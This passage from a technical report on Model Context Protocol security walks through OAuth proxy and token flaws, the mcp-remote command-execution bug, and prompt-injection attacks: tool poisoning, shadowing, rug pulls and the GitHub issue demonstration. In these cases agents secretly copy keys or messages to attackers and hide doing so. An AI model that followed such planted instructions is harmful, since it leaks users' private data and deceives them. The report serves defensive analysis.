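4. Her browser goes to the calendar service, which sees the proxy's familiar identifier and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
5. The calendar service sends a code to the proxy. The proxy then issues its own code and sends that to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and can now read her calendar through the proxy.

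PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the login and has the verifier.

The early page's one-sentence remedy is that a proxy with a fixed identifier MUST obtain the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding the user to the other service. That rule is right, but a developer could follow it and still leave a gap. A later version explains that an attacker can craft a link that bypasses the consent page if the proxy sets the login-tracking cookie before the user approves. The later version also requires the consent page to name the client and show its permissions and return address.

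The maintainers had specified the vulnerable arrangement themselves. In the March revision's third-party login, the MCP server acted as a client to the third-party authorization server and as an authorization server to the MCP client. On the same page, the maintainers strongly recommended dynamic registration. They told developers to validate redirect URIs and to "consider security implications of token chaining", but they didn't describe this attack. The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attack still applies to some proxies.

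### Token passthrough

The June revision forbids what the security page calls token passthrough, in which an MCP server takes whatever token the client presents and forwards it to an existing API. Passthrough is the easiest way to put a server in front of an API because the developer doesn't need to store tokens or arrange a second login. Under the revision, an MCP server MUST NOT accept a token that the authorization server issued for some other service, and it MUST NOT send the client's token on to an API. It has to obtain a separate token for the API.

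If the calendar proxy forwards tokens without checking them, a thief who has stolen a calendar token elsewhere can use the proxy to fetch the data. The calendar service's logs may then show a request that seems to come from someone other than the proxy, and the proxy may be unable to tell one client from another, so the theft will be hard to investigate. Forwarded tokens can also bypass any limits the calendar service places on requests based on a token's intended recipient.

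A tester can check the first half of this rule by sending the MCP server a valid token for a different service and seeing whether the server refuses it. The second half is harder to check from outside, though the operator of the API can look at the tokens the API receives.

A developer who follows the ban has to make the MCP server a client of the API, often with one fixed identifier. The confused deputy attack exploits this kind of proxy, so the developer also needs to ask the user for consent for each MCP client.

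### The mcp-remote flaw

On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the June revision, the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote that let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer during the login flow. This popular open-source tool was for hosts that could connect only to local servers. The host starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and the tool passes the messages on to a remote one.

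JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the remote code execution (RCE) attack through the login process. The user adds a malicious server's address to the host's configuration. When mcp-remote connects, the server refuses the request, as any protected server would, and mcp-remote asks for the metadata file. The attacker has replaced the login page's address in that file with text that contains a command. mcp-remote tries to open this text as an address in the browser. On Windows it does so through PowerShell, a program that runs typed commands, and PowerShell executes the attacker's command without the user ever seeing a login page.

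On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over what they did. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. JFrog rated its severity 9.6 out of 10 and said it was the first time that connecting to an untrusted remote MCP server had led to full remote code execution on a user's machine in a real-world scenario. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit the flaw if the user connected without encryption.

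It is hard to know whether anyone exploited the vulnerability. Its record at GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that entry 24 minutes after the record appeared.

The mcp-remote flaw was mainly a programming error, and no revision of MCP called for passing untrusted text to a command interpreter. But the specification also had a gap, because the March and June revisions required login addresses to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, but did not require clients to check for it before opening an address. The official TypeScript SDK took the address from the server's metadata and passed it to mcp-remote, so developers who relied on the SDK could easily assume that the address was safe to open.

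JFrog also managed to start a program with text that began like an ordinary web address, so checking for a web address would not have been enough. The later security page therefore has two rules. Clients MUST reject login addresses that don't use HTTP or HTTPS (with plain HTTP allowed only for local development), and they MUST NOT use a command shell to open any login address.

The same page also warns that, during discovery, a malicious server's metadata could direct a client running in a company's data centre to an address on the company's internal network, or to the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. It tells developers of such clients to take precautions and recommends blocking private network addresses. The early copy of the page mentions neither danger, although clients had been fetching and opening addresses supplied by unfamiliar servers since the March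 revision.

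## Tool poisoning: the April 2025 disclosure and the specification's answer

A server can pass every check in the OAuth scheme and still send the model a hostile tool description, because OAuth controls who may call the server, not what the server sends. Two researchers at Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI agents, named this attack tool poisoning on 1 April 2025, six days after the date on specification revision 2025-03-26.

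The attack described in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) works because the model receives each tool's full description, while the user typically sees only a shortened version or the tool's name. Whoever writes the description can therefore give the model long instructions without the user noticing.

*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a server can steer the model before anyone calls one of its tools. The consent principle of November 2024 covers calling a tool, but the model reads the tool's description as soon as the client connects. Trail of Bits argues that this undermines MCP's core security principles. That is a little too strong, because the thefts that Invariant demonstrated still required a tool call, which the host asked the user to approve, though the user may not have been able to tell what she was approving.

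### A tool that adds two numbers

The researchers, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, wrote a server with one tool, which added two numbers. Besides the numbers, the tool took a free-text note as a third argument. In the tool's description, they hid an instruction for the model to read certain files on the user's computer and copy their contents into the note. They also told the model not to mention the files and to talk about arithmetic in the meantime.

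They connected the server to Cursor, a popular AI code editor, and used the tool for a simple addition. Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers. One of the files was Cursor's list of MCP servers, where users often store the credentials for those servers. Anyone who steals that file may be able to get into every service the user has connected.

The other file was an SSH key, which programmers use to log in to remote machines. The researchers' accounts differ on whether it was the private key, which its owner must keep secret, or the public key, which is safe to share. In the Invariant notice, the model reads the private key. A separate account, published under the username lbeurerkellner, refers to the public key in its code but lists the private key among the stolen data in the surrounding text. The leak of the configuration file is serious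 even without the key.

Cursor asked the user to confirm or refuse the call, as the specification recommends. But its dialog showed a simple summary with the tool's name, and even the expanded view cut off the arguments, so the user could see a request to add two numbers but not the key.

One weakness of the experiment is that Beurer-Kellner ran the malicious server locally. A local server usually has the user's permissions, so it could have read the same files without the model's help. Tool poisoning gives an attacker more when the server is remote, or in a sandbox that blocks access to the user's files, because the model can read files that the server can't. The poisoned server also needs no suspicious code. Its function receives a note and returns a sum, so a scanner that looks for programs reading private files would find nothing.

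### Tool shadowing

In tool shadowing, the attacker uses one tool's description to change how the model uses another tool, which may belong to a different server. Invariant tested this by connecting Cursor to a trustworthy server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description gave a false technical reason why all email had to go to an address that belonged to the attacker.

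When the user asked Cursor to send an email to a named recipient, the agent sent it to the attacker instead. The attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call, and the agent did not mention the change.

The malicious server never had to run its tool. It only supplied a paragraph of text, which the model read when the client connected. The email server worked correctly, receiving a valid request and delivering the message. An investigator reading the interaction log would see only the trusted tool in use.

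This attack doesn't have the weakness of the first experiment. Even a local program with the user's permissions would often have trouble sending mail from an account without the password, but the model already had permission to use the email tool.

### Rug pulls and the WhatsApp demonstration

In a rug pull, the attacker changes a tool's description after the user has approved it, so reading the description before approval doesn't protect her. Invariant compared the problem to software package indexes such as Python's PyPI, where an attacker can upload a harmless package and add harmful code later. With a remote MCP server, the attack works without the user installing an update, because the client fetches the descriptions from the server.

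Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, demonstrates an attack that combines a rug pull with shadowing. The user has a legitimate server that gives the agent access to her WhatsApp account. She also installs a server with a tool that returns a random fact of the day.

1. At installation, the tool has a one-line description that matches what it does. The user reads it and approves the tool.
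2. The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description under the same name. The new text contains instructions for using WhatsApp. The client doesn't notify her.
3. She asks the agent to check her chats and later to send somebody a message.
4. The agent replaces the recipient with the attacker's phone number and adds her message history to the text.
5. The host asks her to approve the message. She approves, and the WhatsApp server sends it.

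The dialog in the fifth step showed more than the one in the addition experiment, but it was still misleading. The recipient appeared as a raw phone number, which means little to someone who looks people up by name. The message looked like a short greeting because the attacker's instructions had put a long run of spaces after the greeting, which pushed the stolen text off the right-hand side of the box. Cursor also hid the scrollbar that would have revealed the text.

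The agent could leak only chats that were already in the conversation, so the attack required an earlier request to list them. Someone who uses an assistant to handle her messages would easily meet that condition.

Isolating the malicious server would not have helped, as Invariant points out, because that server only supplied text. Monitoring its network traffic would not have helped much either, since the stolen messages left through WhatsApp. The attacker can also choose when to swap the description, or swap it only for certain users, so a security researcher who installs the same server may never see the malicious version.

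### How often the attack succeeds

Invariant's posts show that these attacks can work, but do not report how many attempts they took or how often the model ignored the instruction. The researchers used a real product on their own machines, and neither post reports a victim. The notice also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier as susceptible, based on their shared mechanism, though both its experiments used Cursor.

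SkillSafe's blog post *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper in which automated attacks on 12 AI agents succeeded up to 84.2% of the time. The paper concerns implicit poisoning, in which the poisoned tool itself never runs, as in the WhatsApp case. The figure is the highest rate the paper reports, for the worst combination of agent and attack, and the rates for most other combinations could be much lower. It also doesn't measure how often a person would have stopped the call at a confirmation dialog.

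A much lower rate would still be a problem, because the poisoned description stays in the model's input in every session until the user removes the server, without further action by the attacker. If an attack works in 5% of sessions, independently each time, the chance that it works at least once in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### The sentence of 26 March

Invariant claimed in its notice that "MCP's security model assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy and benign." But the tool safety section in revision 2025-03-26 of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already included a warning that "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations should be considered untrusted", unless they come from a trusted server.

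The launch revision of the Model Context Protocol (2024) has the same list of tool-safety principles without this sentence, so the maintainers added it between the two editions. The published notice came six days after the second, so it did not prompt the addition. A private warning may have, but neither of Beurer-Kellner's accounts mentions one.

The warning more likely arose from tool annotations, labels for a tool's effects that the same revision introduced. The protocol's March changelog lists the annotations among the major changes but doesn't mention the warning. In a later post, the maintainers recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the review how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised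 by treating every annotation as a hint, untrusted by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

This history affects how much the sentence covers. Read literally, "descriptions of tool behavior" includes the tool description that Invariant poisoned, and "such as" makes annotations only one example. But the maintainers narrowed the rule where they made it an absolute requirement. On the July 2026 tools page, clients MUST consider tool annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The page has no equivalent requirement for the description field. The broader sentence, which appears unchanged in the November 2025 revision, is not a formal recommendation because its "should" is lowercase.

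A rule that works for annotations is hard to apply to descriptions. A client that distrusts a label saying a tool only reads data can ignore the label and ask the user for confirmation anyway. It can't ignore the description in the same way, because the model needs some account of what the tool does to choose it and fill in its arguments. The specification has no guidance on handling a description that a client must use but may not trust. It could have recommended that clients show the text to the user, scan it for instructions about other tools, or replace it with a description the host's developer has checked.

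The exception for trusted servers also weakens the sentence, which doesn't define them. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. By that standard, every server the user has connected is trusted, including the one that supplied a fact of the day, so the warning applies to none of them.

Invariant was therefore wrong about the text of the specification but largely right about how clients behaved. Elsewhere in its notice, it says more fairly that the "current implementation" of MCP places too much trust in tool descriptions. The maintainers had published a warning six days before Invariant named the attack, but developers had already been building clients for four months on a revision without it, and many had too little time to act on the new one.

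### Willison's argument

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, responded to both of Invariant's posts on 9 April. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) wrote that the vulnerabilities are "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself". They arise whenever developers give a language model tools and also expose it to text that an attacker may have written. An attack needs both, because the text carries the attacker's instructions and the tools let the model act on them, for example by sending out a user's messages. Any AI product can combine the two, with or without MCP.

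His argument is strong for prompt injection in general, and he supported it by noting that the WhatsApp server could be vulnerable even with no malicious server installed. It is less convincing for tool poisoning. When a product has built-in tools, its maker writes the descriptions. MCP itself lets strangers write them, delivers them to the model automatically, and allows them to change later. The maintainers made a similar concession about combinations of tools in their March 2026 post. They wrote that any agent with unrestricted access to a command line is exposed to injection, but that MCP makes it easy to assemble a dangerous set of tools from several servers.

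Willison wrote that he didn't know what to suggest about prompt injection in general, a problem developers had known about for more than two and a half years. But he thought clients could prevent rug pulls by showing users the initial tool descriptions and alerting them to any change.

He also quoted the specification's recommendations that a human be able to deny tool calls and that applications make clear which tools the model can use, show a visible sign when a tool runs, and ask for confirmation. He suggested treating "those SHOULDs as if they were MUSTs".

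This is good advice, but it would not have stopped either of the main attacks. Cursor already asked for confirmation. The shadowing attacks didn't need the malicious tool to run, so a visible sign when a tool runs would not have exposed it. A list of the tools available to the model would have shown the malicious ones as an adding tool and a fact-of-the-day tool.

The recommendation that clients show the user a tool's inputs before each call would have helped more. Cursor's dialog fell short of it in the addition experiment. In the WhatsApp case, the dialog arguably complied, since the user could read the whole message by scrolling far enough. A stricter rule would therefore also have to require the dialog to make the whole input visible, or at least to warn the user when some of it is hidden. Willison addressed this separately by advising client developers not to hide horizontal scrollbars.

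Even showing the user everything a tool is about to send has limits. He noted that an attacker can have the model encode the stolen text in base64, a format that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. The user would then not recognize her own messages.

### Invariant's three requests

The Invariant notice ends by recommending that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin those descriptions so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and put stricter barriers between servers. Invariant called for changes to the protocol as well as to clients and servers. None of the five revisions of the specification, from 2024-11-05 to 2026-07-28, requires any of these three measures.

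#### Visible descriptions

The overview pages of November 2024, March 2025 and November 2025 say that users should understand what each tool does before authorizing its use. The "should" is lowercase, and a host could try to meet it with a summary. The July 2026 revision says that applications SHOULD make clear "which tools are being exposed to the AI model", and a list of names would satisfy this. The same page defines the description field as a "human-readable description of functionality", but no rule requires a host to let a human read it.

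A requirement to show the text would be easy to write and test. It would need to cover the tool's main description and any descriptions of its arguments, because the model reads both. Invariant also wanted the interface to distinguish text meant for the user from text meant for the model, perhaps by color.

Few people would read every tool description. Someone who connects five servers with ten tools each would face fifty, most of them dull and harmless. But if everyone receives the same text, a few careful readers can protect the rest by reporting a malicious server. The requirement would help less against an attacker who shows the hostile version only to selected users.

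#### Pinning by hash

Invariant suggested that clients check a tool's description against a hash before running the tool. When the user approved a tool, the client would store a hash of its name, description and arguments. Each time it fetched the tool list again, it would recompute the hash. If even one character had changed, the hashes would differ, and the client could withhold the tool and show the user the old and new text side by side.

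This would have caught the WhatsApp attack at the second step. It doesn't depend on the server, so a hostile operator can't disable it, and the client doesn't have to determine whether a text is malicious.

The specification instead lets servers notify clients when their tool list changes. The launch revision already let servers declare that they would send these notices. In the July 2026 revision, a server that has declared this SHOULD notify clients that have subscribed, and the list MAY change over time. This helps when an honest server adds a feature, but it offers almost no protection against a rug pull because it relies on the attacker to announce the change. Even a client that receives the notice can fetch the new list and pass it to the model, since no rule requires it to ask the user again.

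One July change comes closer to addressing the problem. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, tool lists no longer vary per connection. The tools page prohibits such variation with a MUST NOT and recommends that servers return tools in the same order every time. The maintainers give caching and lower costs as the reasons for the fixed order, but a stable list also makes hashes more practical, because a client can treat any difference as a real change. An attacker will ignore the rule, and could often claim to comply with it, since the list may still change over time and may differ according to the caller's credentials.

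Pinning has drawbacks that may explain some of the reluctance. Developers fix typos and clarify instructions, and each correction would produce an alert. Users who see many harmless alerts will start to approve them without reading them. Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was hostile from the beginning, or against a server that keeps its description and changes what the tool does. These are reasons to combine pinning with other measures, but they don't explain why the specification doesn't even recommend that clients ask for approval again when a description changes.

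#### Barriers between servers

The specification's launch revision already included the principle behind this request from Invariant, which is that servers should not see into one another. Its architecture page made the host responsible for enforcing that principle, and the March 2025 revision has the same text.

This principle keeps one server from reading another's messages directly, and it did so in Invariant's experiments. The malicious server reached the email and WhatsApp servers through the model's shared input, as Beurer-Kellner explains, and never contacted them directly. The architecture page makes hosts responsible for enforcing the boundaries but doesn't explain how to enforce them in that shared input, the one place they fail.

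Beurer-Kellner wondered about a cross-origin policy for MCP, like the one in web browsers. A browser prevents a page on one website from reading the user's data on another by keeping the pages apart in memory and checking each request between them. A host can't separate the text a model reads in that way, but it could run a separate conversation for each server, so that text from one never reaches the model while it is using another. It could also track where data came from and block it from being passed to certain tools.

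Either measure would take away part of what people use MCP for. The same architecture page lists combining multiple servers "seamlessly" as a design principle. Someone who asks an assistant to find a meeting in her calendar and email the details to a colleague wants information to go from one server to another. A strict barrier would block her request along with the attack, and a host that asks her to approve each transfer would again be showing dialogs that people stop reading.

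The July 2026 revision contains one concrete rule for clients connected to several servers. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the client SHOULD tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix to each name. This prevents a hostile server from receiving calls meant for another server's tool merely because the names match, but it doesn't prevent shadowing through descriptions. In both of Invariant's shadowing attacks, the hostile text already used a prefix to identify the tool it wanted the model to misuse.

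## Injection through trusted servers, and the risk labels called tool annotations

Each attack that Invariant Labs published in April 2025 used a malicious server. On 26 May, two of its researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, showed that an attacker doesn't need one. They left GitHub's official MCP server and its tool descriptions unchanged, and planted their instructions in data on GitHub.

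### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a GitHub account with one public repository, or project folder, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The user has connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus.

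1. The attacker files an issue on the game's repository. It complains that the author deserves more recognition and asks for a public write-up about him, with a list of his other projects. It also claims that he doesn't care about privacy.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude fetches the issues through GitHub's server and reads the planted one.
4. Claude then reads the private repositories, which it can do because the user's access covers them.
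5. It opens a pull request (a proposed change) on the game's repository and puts what it has learned into the text. The repository is public, so the attacker can read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and his salary. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so nobody was harmed.

The user had approved a connection to his whole account and asked the assistant to look at some issues. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack at the fourth or fifth step. Invariant argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gives no figures. A user who does that while working on a public project may not realize that the same tool also reads private ones. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability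 in GitHub MCP* adds that even a user who leaves the dialogs on is protected only if he checks every detail of every action.

Invariant calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but also explains that the code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem alone. That explanation is more accurate than calling it a vulnerability in the server. GitHub could still reduce the risk by showing the agent only text from people who already have permission to change the repository, a suggestion DevClass describes. That filter would have hidden the planted issue, but also most public bug reports, which users often want the agent to read.

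The rules on sanitizing and validating results on the Model Context Protocol tools page are little help here. A programmer can sanitize a web page by removing its scripts, but the planted issue had no scripts to remove. It was a few sentences of ordinary English, and a real admirer of the game might have made some of the same requests.

Invariant recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting it to one repository per session. Invariant also sells software that enforces such rules. The one-repository limit would have stopped the attack at the fourth step, but it would also stop a programmer from having the agent copy a fix between projects. Invariant's sample rule covers only GitHub, so data could still leave through another server. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a model with extensive safety training, but Invariant doesn't report how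 often it succeeded, and later models may resist it better.

### The lethal trifecta

On the same day, Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called the case "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection". He had worried that people would combine several servers, one that can access private data, one that reads hostile text, and perhaps a third that can send data out, but GitHub's server does all three.

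He explained the idea more fully on 16 June in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that has these three capabilities:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to text or images that an attacker may control;
- a way to send information to the outside world.

This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing. But the third is difficult to remove, because almost anything that connects to the web can send data out. For example, the address of an image that a tool loads, or of a link that the user clicks, can contain the stolen text.

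Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Vendors can't do that when users assemble their own set of tools, as MCP encourages them to do. Willison therefore advised users to avoid combining the three capabilities at all. This advice is safe, but it rules out an assistant that reads and answers a user's email, which needs all three.

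The trifecta also describes only data theft. An agent that reads hostile text and has a tool for deleting files can do serious damage without access to private data or a way to send data out.

This risk depends on everything the model can read and do in one conversation. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026, gives the example of a tool that searches email. The tool supplies two of the three capabilities, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, because the mailbox is private and anyone can send a message to it. It becomes dangerous if another tool can send data out. The user may have connected that other tool weeks earlier and approved each one separately, without ever seeing a dialog about the two together.

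The post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested that the host treat a session as tainted once the model has read untrusted text. The host would then block any action that could send data out, or ask the user to approve it. In the GitHub case, fetching the issues would taint the session, and the pull request would need fresh approval even if the user had chosen "Always Allow". To apply this rule, the host has to know which tools read private data, which bring in outside text and which can send data out.

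### Four hints and their defaults

MCP has had labels of roughly this kind, called tool annotations, since revision 2025-03-26. A server may attach them to each of its tools. One annotation is a display title, and the other four are true-or-false hints.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog if the hint is true |
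| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add to them | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if the hint is true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without labels can change things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Developers who want fewer confirmation dialogs therefore have a reason to add labels.

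These hints would have done little against the GitHub attack, even if the labels had been correct. Listing issues and reading files are read-only actions, so a client that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools would have allowed them silently. Opening a pull request adds content without deleting any, so a client that warns only about destructive tools would have allowed that too. A client that asks for confirmation before using any tool that isn't read-only would have stopped at the pull request, but the text would already have contained the private details, and only a user who read it carefully would have caught them.

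The open-world hint comes closest to covering the trifecta, because it would mark the list of issues as a possible source of hostile text. But it doesn't distinguish a tool that brings text in from one that can send data out, and none of the four hints marks private data.

### Can a client use a hint it doesn't trust?

Justin Spahr-Summers, who raised this question during the review, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal for annotations, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers, even the title.

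The defaults strengthen Hosmer's position. They already assume the worst on all four points, so a label can only make a tool look safer than the client would otherwise assume. A malicious server gains by labeling its deletion tool read-only, whereas a correct "destructive" label adds no information for a client that follows the defaults. Such a client can therefore ignore an untrusted server's hints without losing any protection.

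Reading the annotations can still be useful. Clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to Hungerford and colleagues, and a client that normally lets unlabelled tools run could at least stop when a server labels a tool as destructive. Many unfamiliar servers are also honest, and their labels can help a client decide which of fifty tools need the most prominent warning.

The maintainers compromised by leaving the decision to each client, but the reference for the project's C# software kit is closer to Hosmer's view. It warns that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

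The specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, but this rule is hard to test. A tester could write a server that labels a deletion tool as read-only and see whether a client skips the confirmation dialog. The client's developer could then reply that the tester had installed the server, which most clients treat as a sign of trust.

Hosmer was probably right about the title, too. Hungerford and colleagues consider it harmless even from an untrusted server, because they think the worst outcome is a bad display name. But when a confirmation dialog shows little more than a tool's name, as in Invariant's first tool poisoning experiment, the user relies on that name to decide whether to approve the call.

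### What the labels had achieved after a year

In March 2026, clients most commonly used annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking, but list the files that a deletion tool is about to remove. The post also suggests that a company could let annotations from its internal servers set policy, while treating those from unknown servers as information only. The company could also feed annotations into a program that enforces rules, such as blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. Such a program can check annotations against other evidence, so not every annotation has to be true.

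A label doesn't help the model resist a planted instruction, and a server can lie about what its tools do. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, which work whether or not the label is accurate.

Many servers had no annotations, no client let users filter tools by them, and none displayed them in approval dialogs. Only one of the 18 tools in the project's own example server had annotations until olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, added them to all 18. The maintainers merged the change on 17 May 2026, almost 14 months after the revision that introduced annotations. Developers who used the server as a model before then would have seen mostly tools without annotations.

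GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on, was the closest thing to a filter in use. It would have blocked the route that Invariant used, because the agent could not have opened a pull request. The agent could still have read the planted issue and the private repositories, so adding a second server that could send data out would have made a leak possible again. The 17% figure suggests that a fair number of people will accept a simple restriction, but it is weak evidence about annotations in general, because it concerns one server's setting and a client can ignore hints.

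The post attributes part of the unevenness to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels than MCP has. This split makes it harder to agree on new annotations, because the agent developers would barely use them.

### Proposals for better labels

Five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open in March 2026. Trust and Sensitivity Annotations (SEP-1913) and a broad set of labels for company policy and user interfaces (SEP-1984) were drafts, which means a maintainer had agreed to sponsor them. The other three each proposed a single label (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`) and were not yet drafts.

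The Model Context Protocol's post offers five questions for judging tool annotations. The most useful is what a client would do differently because of the label. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had raised this question about an early version of SEP-1984, writing that the answer wasn't clear to him. The others are whether the label needs trust to be useful, whether a private field would work as well, whether the label helps with combinations of tools, and whether it is a hint or really a guarantee, which would belong in the authorization system or the sandbox.

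#### Labels for each call

A label applies to the whole tool, so a tool that can both read and delete files must be labeled destructive. The client then asks for confirmation even when the model only wants to read, and the user gets used to clicking yes. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that the client first send the server the tool's name and intended arguments, and that the server return labels for that particular call. SamMorrowDrums is Sam Morrow of GitHub, who co-wrote the March post.

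He had run into a similar permissions problem on GitHub's own server. He wanted to let users read public repositories without granting access to private ones, but one tool covers both, and the server couldn't request the wider permission only when a call needed it. He called this "currently not solvable". This limitation made it harder to follow Invariant's advice to narrow the agent's access.

Morrow's method creates a risk with a malicious server because the client would send the arguments before deciding whether to ask the user. In the tool poisoning attack where the model copied a private file into an argument, the server would have the file before any dialog appeared. A client could avoid this by using the method only with servers it trusts, but it would still need a way to decide which servers to trust.

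#### Labels on results

SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, is better suited to the GitHub attack because it would let a server label the data it returns as well as the tool. The server could label private or sensitive data, text from outside and suspected malicious activity, and it could label each item in a list of search results separately. The labels would stay with the session as the agent continued working.

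With these labels, GitHub's server could mark the issues as text from outside and the files as private. When Claude tried to open the public pull request, the client would detect that the session contained both and could block the action or ask the user. GitHub is honest in this scenario, so its labels would be trustworthy, which the original hints often aren't. The scheme still depends on clients to act on the labels. In a long session that mixes email, web pages and company files, nearly everything would soon be both private and tainted, and the client would again ask the user about almost every step.

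### Annotations in late 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, set up an Interest Group, facilitated by Morrow and Reichel, to consider the proposals together. The charter refers to six proposals and lists four of them as drafts, including SEP-1862 and SEP-1913. The group can only make recommendations.

Progress has been slow. kapil8811 submitted reference code for SEP-1913 to the group's experimental repository in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, but it was still awaiting approval in April. That repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), had three stars in June, a sign that few developers were following it. The July 2026 revision added none of the proposed annotations, and none appears in the Model Context Protocol list of final and accepted proposals, which has entries up to October 2026.

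Proposals to change tool annotations are unlikely to advance quickly. The August 2026 roadmap post names five priority areas, and tool annotations are not among them. Proposals outside those areas wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. The November version of the roadmap has an item on annotations, but it concerns labels for a piece of content's audience and priority. The maintainers may deprecate those labels because few developers use them. A proposal would have to be final by about mid-January to be included in the revision due on 30 March 2027. If none is, the four hints will have stayed the same for more than two years.

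Meanwhile, some hosts are moving away from the dialogs that the hints were mainly meant to control. Willison reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, software decides whether most actions may go ahead, without asking the user. Labels could still help such software, perhaps more than they help a tired user, but it would need information about private data and outgoing channels, which the four existing hints don't cover.

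## Elicitation: letting a server ask the user, 2025 to 2026

Before the model calls a tool, the host may ask the user whether to allow the call. Revision 2025-06-18 added elicitation, which lets the server ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation during a tool call. The client shows the user the question and returns the answer to the server.

The host's developer designs the approval dialog and decides how much of the tool call it shows. With elicitation, the server's developer writes the question, so a dishonest developer can put their own words in front of the user inside an application she trusts.

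### Forms in June 2025

*Elicitation* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the page that introduced the feature, describes a request as a message in ordinary language and a schema. The schema lists the fields the server requests, so that the client can build a form. The maintainers kept the schema simple, with text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and lists of choices.

The user can accept, which sends the contents of the form, or decline. If she closes the dialog without choosing, the client reports that she cancelled. The page suggests that a server might offer an alternative if she declines and ask again later if she cancels.

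Suppose a user tells her assistant to clear out her old drafts.

1. The model requests the server's deletion tool with the search term "draft". The host asks the user to approve the call, and she does.
2. The server searches her files and finds three matches. One is a contract she is still working on.
3. Before deleting anything, the server sends an elicitation that lists the three files and asks for confirmation.
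4. She notices the contract and declines.
5. The client returns her answer, and the server leaves the files alone.

The host could not have asked this question, because it had only the search term. An honest server can therefore catch mistakes that the host's approval dialog misses.

Elicitation has two pitfalls for developers. "Accept" means only that the user submitted the form. If the form has a yes-or-no field for deleting files, she can select "no" and submit it, and a server that checks only for "accept" would delete them anyway. Also, since November 2025, clients that support default values SHOULD pre-fill the form with them, so a server can present the user with a "yes" she never chose.

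The server also can't tell whether a person answered. An accepted form is supposed to mean that the user explicitly approved, but a client running unattended could send the same reply.

### A dishonest server's form

Suppose the user has connected a weather server whose operator wants her GitHub password. When she asks for a forecast, the server sends a form with a message that her GitHub login has expired and she must re-enter her password. The form appears in the same window where she has been working with GitHub. If she fills it in, the client sends the password to the weather server. The attacker doesn't need to mislead the model, because the form goes to the user.

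Under the June revision, servers MUST NOT use elicitation to request sensitive information. But the weather server's operator will ignore that rule, and the revision only recommends safeguards for the client. Applications SHOULD make clear which server is asking, let the user review her answers, and offer clear ways to refuse.

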